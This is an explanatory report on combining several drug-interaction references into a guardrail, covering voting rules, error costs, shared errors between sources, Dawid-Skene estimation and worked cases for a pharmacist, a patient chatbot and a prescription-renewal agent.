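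| Rule | Harmful pairs caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one reference | 14.0 | 98 |
| Flag if any reference flags (union) | 19.5 | 266 |
| Flag if at least two of three flag | 15.7 | 27 |
| Flag only if all three flag | 6.9 | 1 |

Requiring two flags catches more harmful pairs than following one reference, with less than a third of the false alarms. The union rule catches 3.78 more harmful pairs than requiring two flags but adds 238 false alarms, so it is better only if one missed interaction does more harm than about 63 false alarms (238/3.78).

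Sorting the pairs by how many references flag them gives the same result:

| References that flag the pair | Harmful pairs | Harmless pairs | Chance of harm | Flag if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 714 | 0.08% | 1,323 false alarms |
| One | 3.8 | 238 | 1.6% | 63 false alarms |
| Two | 8.8 | 26 | 25% | 3 false alarms |
| Three | 6.9 | 1 | 88% | 0.14 false alarms |

These thresholds assume that every warning works. If clinicians tire of the extra warnings and act on a smaller share overall, the union rule loses some of its advantage. If that share falls by more than 19%, the union rule prevents less harm than requiring two flags, no matter how harmful a missed interaction is.

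Following one reference can still be best if it is much better than the others. Suppose one reference flagged 95% of harmful pairs and 2% of harmless ones. Alone, it would catch 19 harmful pairs with 20 false alarms. Requiring flags from at least two of the three references, including the two weaker ones, would catch 17.8 with 13 false alarms. Following the good reference alone would be better if a miss is worse than about five false alarms. But a builder would need evidence about which reference is that good, and the outcome studies so far don't provide it.

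Escalating every split would send about 277 pairs to a person, 13 of them harmful. At the Dutch panel's pace of five minutes per pair, reviewing them would take about 23 hours. If the person judged every pair correctly, escalation would catch as many harmful pairs as the union rule does, while raising only one false alarm.

The formula also limits how much a review can save. Without a review, the guardrail can already take the smaller of its two risks, *pH* and (1 − *p*)*C*, so even a perfect review saves no more than that amount, which is always less than *C*. Escalation therefore makes little sense if a false alarm wastes only the few minutes that a review would take, but it makes more sense if a false alarm could leave a patient without medicine.

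The table has no row for a consensus list because a panel uses information that the three references don't contain. A perfect list of 15 pairs would catch 15 harmful pairs with no false alarms. It would beat the two-flag rule unless a miss were more than about 40 times as bad as a false alarm.

Showing the disagreement would produce 285 messages, as many as the union rule. But the reader could see whether one, two or three references flagged the pair. In this example, the chance of harm rises from 1.6% when one reference flags a pair to 88% when all three do.

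### When the references share mistakes

The example assumes that the references make mistakes independently, but their editors read many of the same sources. In *Identifying Common Methods Used by Drug Interaction Experts for Finding Evidence* (2019), Grizzle, Horn and colleagues surveyed 20 experts, 13 of whom edited drug references. All 20 searched PubMed and 18 used product labels. Nine used Lexicomp and eight used Micromedex, so an editor may read a rival's entry before writing one. The survey does not show how often editors adopt a rival's conclusion, and only 29% of the people invited took part.

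Suppose that for some share of the pairs, one reference makes the judgement and the other two copy it. They judge the remaining pairs independently, with the same error rates as before. Each cell below gives the harmful pairs caught, then the false alarms:

| Share copied | Union | At least two of three | All three | Chance of harm if all three flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.5 / 266 | 15.7 / 27 | 6.9 / 1 | 88% |
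| 10% | 18.9 / 249 | 15.5 / 34 | 7.6 / 11 | 41% |
| 50% | 16.7 / 182 | 14.8 / 63 | 10.4 / 49 | 17% |
| 100% | 14.0 / 98 | 14.0 / 98 | 14.0 / 98 | 12.5% |

The union rule catches 5.5 more harmful pairs than a single reference when no judgements are copied, 2.7 more when half are, and no more when all are. Unanimous flags lose their value much faster. If only a tenth of the judgements are copied, the chance of harm after a unanimous flag falls by more than half. Copying also makes escalation less effective, because a copied mistake looks like agreement and is never sent to a person.

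The break-even point between the union rule and the two-flag rule stays at 63 until everything is copied. Copying reduces the extra catches and the extra false alarms in the same proportion, so the choice between the two rules matters less, but the better rule stays the same.

A formula from survey statistics, the Kish effective sample size, converts *k* sources into an equivalent number of independent ones:

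effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *φ* is the average correlation between the sources' errors. In the example, this correlation equals the share copied, both among harmful pairs and among harmless ones. With half copied, three references are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones.

Researchers have used this formula to study panels of AI models that grade other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human answers. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent models. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, while independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right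 only 91% of the time.

Choosing drug references from different suppliers may not remove shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors remained across model families and prompt styles. The same arithmetic applies to drug references if they share errors.

A study of drug side effects shows the same pattern. Coste, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series for Drug Safety Signal Detection*, searched four databases of British, American and French patient records for side effects of two classes of antibiotic. They tested 104 side effects listed on British drug labels and, as controls, 58 outcomes that the drugs were not thought to cause. The "if independent" columns below are calculated from the published results for each database alone.

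| Databases that flag the outcome | Known side effects | If independent | Controls | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 88% | 94% | 59% | 71% |
| At least two | 57% | 66% | 26% | 28% |
| At least three | 30% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| All four | 13% | 4% | 10% | 0.4% |

About six of the 58 controls were flagged in all four databases. If the databases' errors were independent, we would expect about none, and unanimous flags would be about nine times as common for known side effects as for controls. They were only 1.3 times as common. One possible reason is that patients take antibiotics when they are ill, and the illness can cause some of the same outcomes in every database. The numbers are small, and some controls may be real side effects that the labels omit.

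Overlap alone can't show how much drug references copy from each other. With no copying, all three references in the worked example would agree on only 2.8% of the pairs that any of them flagged. Kontsioti and colleagues found 15.6% agreement for shared ingredients. The example would reach that figure if 28% of the judgements were copied. It would also reach it with no copying if 178 pairs were harmful instead of 20, because accurate references agree about real dangers.

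Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. Two references that both file an interaction under the wrong salt have probably used the same source. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes statistical models that look for copying in the values that sources share, then account for it when sources conflict. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that this approach is weak when a source copies from a good one, because there are few mistakes to find.

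### Estimating reliability without an answer key

To find mistakes, a builder seems to need an answer key, and the previous tests show how unreliable those can be. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way around this for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. Their method estimates the true answers and each observer's error rates together. For drug references, it would work like this:

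1. Guess how likely each pair is to be harmful, for example from the share of references that flag it.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate how often each reference flags harmful pairs and harmless ones.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the chance that each pair is harmful, giving more weight to the references that seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

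Suppose the method concludes that reference A flags 90% of harmful pairs and 5% of harmless ones, while B and C still flag 70% and 10%. With 20 harmful pairs in 1,000, the odds that a pair flagged only by A is harmful are:

(20/980) × (0.90/0.05) × (0.30/0.90) × (0.30/0.90) ≈ 0.041

That is a chance of about 3.9%, compared with about 0.5% for a pair flagged only by B. A simple count treats these two pairs alike, but the guardrail should flag the first if a miss is more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second only if it is more than about 200 times as bad.

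The method needs at least three references. Each reference either flags a pair or doesn't, so three references can produce eight patterns, which provide seven independent frequencies. These are just enough to estimate the seven unknowns: the share of harmful pairs and two error rates for each reference. Two references provide only three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Even three references leave no data to test the assumption that errors are independent.

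If B copies C, their agreement can make both look accurate, and the method can then give too little weight to A. Kohli tested the method on the nine AI models, along with one that weights each model by its accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved.

The BNF omits some drugs because they are not licensed in Britain. A builder should leave the BNF out of the calculation for those drugs, because recording "no flag" would count a licensing decision as a missed interaction.

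### Facts and judgements

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each pair has one true label and that any reference giving a different label is wrong. This assumption suits a question such as whether clarithromycin raises simvastatin levels, but it suits a severity rating less well.

Suppose two editors agree that a drug combination harms 2% of patients. One thinks a missed interaction is as bad as 100 false alarms, which puts the threshold for a warning at about 1%, so this editor includes a warning. The other thinks it is as bad as 20 false alarms, which puts the threshold at about 4.8%, so this editor leaves the warning out. Neither editor has a fact wrong, so a larger study confirming the 2% would not settle their disagreement.

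The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general argument about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He reasoned that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. One reply is that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Drug references could do the same by publishing how often a combination causes harm, and each guardrail could then apply its own weighting of the possible mistakes, but for most drug pairs nobody has the data to do this.

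Real ratings mix facts with judgements. In the comparison by Hecker and colleagues, MediQ usually rated pairs lower than Stockley's did. If its ratings were always one level lower, the method could learn to translate between the two references' ratings, because it estimates how each reference labels each kind of pair. But if MediQ's editors give a lower rating when monitoring can control the risk, the difference will vary from pair to pair, and the method would treat some of their judgements as errors.

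In *Validation of a transparent decision model to rate drug interactions*, a clinical pharmacologist and a model with explicit rules independently rated 200 possible interactions and agreed on 156. In 30 of the 44 disagreements, the model chose the level just below "contraindicated" and the pharmacologist chose the level below that. This looks like a difference in threshold, since careless errors would probably have been more scattered. The pharmacologist agreed with Micromedex on only 89 cases, partly because Micromedex had no information on 62.

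AI researchers face the same problem when people disagree about which text is harmful. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and people with more education gave lower ones. So some of the disagreement was systematic, but the raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation on their own and 7% in combination, compared with 27% for the prompts' features.

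In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to two collections of content that people had rated safe or unsafe. In the collection with the most complete ratings, the method assigned more than 99% probability to a single label for 98% of the items, even though many raters disagreed. It also estimated that raters recognised truly safe content only 50% to 61% of the time, in effect treating their disagreement as error. Kohli acknowledges that if a single true label exists, the method may be closer to it than the raw ratings are.

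Newer methods allow more than one right answer. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) estimate a separate true label for each group of raters, along with how often each person answers carelessly. They tested this on simulated data with 80% of raters in one group and 20% in another. As the groups disagreed on more items, older methods, including Dawid and Skene's, became worse at recovering the minority's view. NUTMEG recovered both groups' views but was less accurate for the minority.

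A builder could group drug references in a similar way, by whether they grade outcomes or actions. But with three references, one group would have only one member, and the builder couldn't tell whether that reference disagreed because of its values or because of a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes this limit for posts with three raters each, where a two-to-one split may mean that one person misread the post. In Kohli's experiments with ordinary sentences, AI models needed 20 to 50 human ratings per item to learn which items people disagreed about, while the largest comparison of drug references described here had only eight references.

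Builders can still use Dawid and Skene's method for the factual parts of an entry, such as whether one drug raises the level of another. For severity and advice, they should choose *H* and *C* themselves and publish their choice. A hospital that disagrees could then change the numbers without disputing the pharmacology.

### Three users

The table applies the worked example to three users. The ratios are assumed. The last four columns give the total harm from missed interactions and false alarms, measured in false alarms.

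| User and action | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | One reference | Union | At least two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital pharmacist reads an alert | 30 | 278 | 282 | 157 | 395 |
| Chatbot tells a patient not to take the drugs together | 2 | 110 | 267 | 36 | 27 |
| Chatbot tells a patient to ask a pharmacist | 100 | 698 | 320 | 459 | 1,315 |
| Agent holds a renewal for a clinician | 200 | 1,298 | 374 | 891 | 2,629 |

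Requiring two flags produces the smallest loss for the hospital pharmacist. A false alarm wastes a few minutes, and hospital staff may notice some of the harm that the alert misses. The guardrail could interrupt the pharmacist only for pairs with two flags and show the other entries on request.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* suggests that better patient information would help a pharmacist more than another reference would. A large teaching hospital's software produced 38,409 very severe alerts from 2019 to 2021. Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. If those were the cases that mattered, reviewing was worthwhile as long as missing one was worse than doing about 30 needless reviews. Half of the alerts were for a newer anticoagulant combined with a heparin injection. The software also checked for interactions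 over too long a period and ignored test results, such as measurements of the heartbeat's QT interval. Fixing those faults would remove false alarms that the software would otherwise raise with any reference.

For the patient with a chatbot, how bad a false alarm is depends on the wording. "Do not take these together" could lead someone to stop a medicine that prevents a stroke, so a false alarm may be half as bad as a missed interaction. At that ratio, the chance of harm must exceed one in three to justify the instruction. In the example, it does so only when every reference flags the pair. If the references copy half their judgements, even a unanimous flag isn't enough, because the chance of harm is only 17%. The chatbot should therefore base such an instruction on stronger evidence, such as a consensus list, rather than on a count of references. Some pairs are so dangerous that *H* is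 much higher than the table assumes, and for those a smaller chance of harm would justify the same instruction.

The chatbot can say "Keep taking your medicines and ask your pharmacist about these two" after a single flag, because this advice does far less harm if it is wrong. It should combine its flags into one message. For a patient on ten drugs, about 13 of the 45 pairs would have at least one flag at the rates in the example. The patient can ask about all 13 in one conversation, so each further flag takes little extra effort.

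The case for the union rule is strongest when an agent renews prescriptions on its own. A missed interaction is then more likely to reach the patient, because there may be no one checking the prescription before it gets to the pharmacy. The agent should hold any flagged renewal and send it to a clinician, who can approve it if the flag is a false alarm so that the patient doesn't go without medicine.

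The agent should also consider how long the patient has taken the combination. Suppose only 5 in 1,000 long-tolerated pairs are harmful, instead of 20. A single flag would then justify a hold only if a miss were more than about 256 times as bad as a false alarm, so at a ratio of 200 the agent would renew. With two flags, the threshold is about 12, so the agent would still hold. For a recently added drug, the original threshold of 63 applies, so the agent would hold on one flag. Past tolerance is weaker evidence when the patient's kidneys are failing or the dose has changed, so the agent should treat those cases like new combinations.

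Omissions that the references share are most dangerous for this agent. If the references copy half their judgements, the union rule misses 3.3 of the 20 harmful pairs instead of 0.5, and no one may be checking the renewals the rule lets through. Adding another reference that draws on the same sources wouldn't help much. The agent needs a check that doesn't depend on the references, such as asking every patient on an anticoagulant about bleeding before each renewal.
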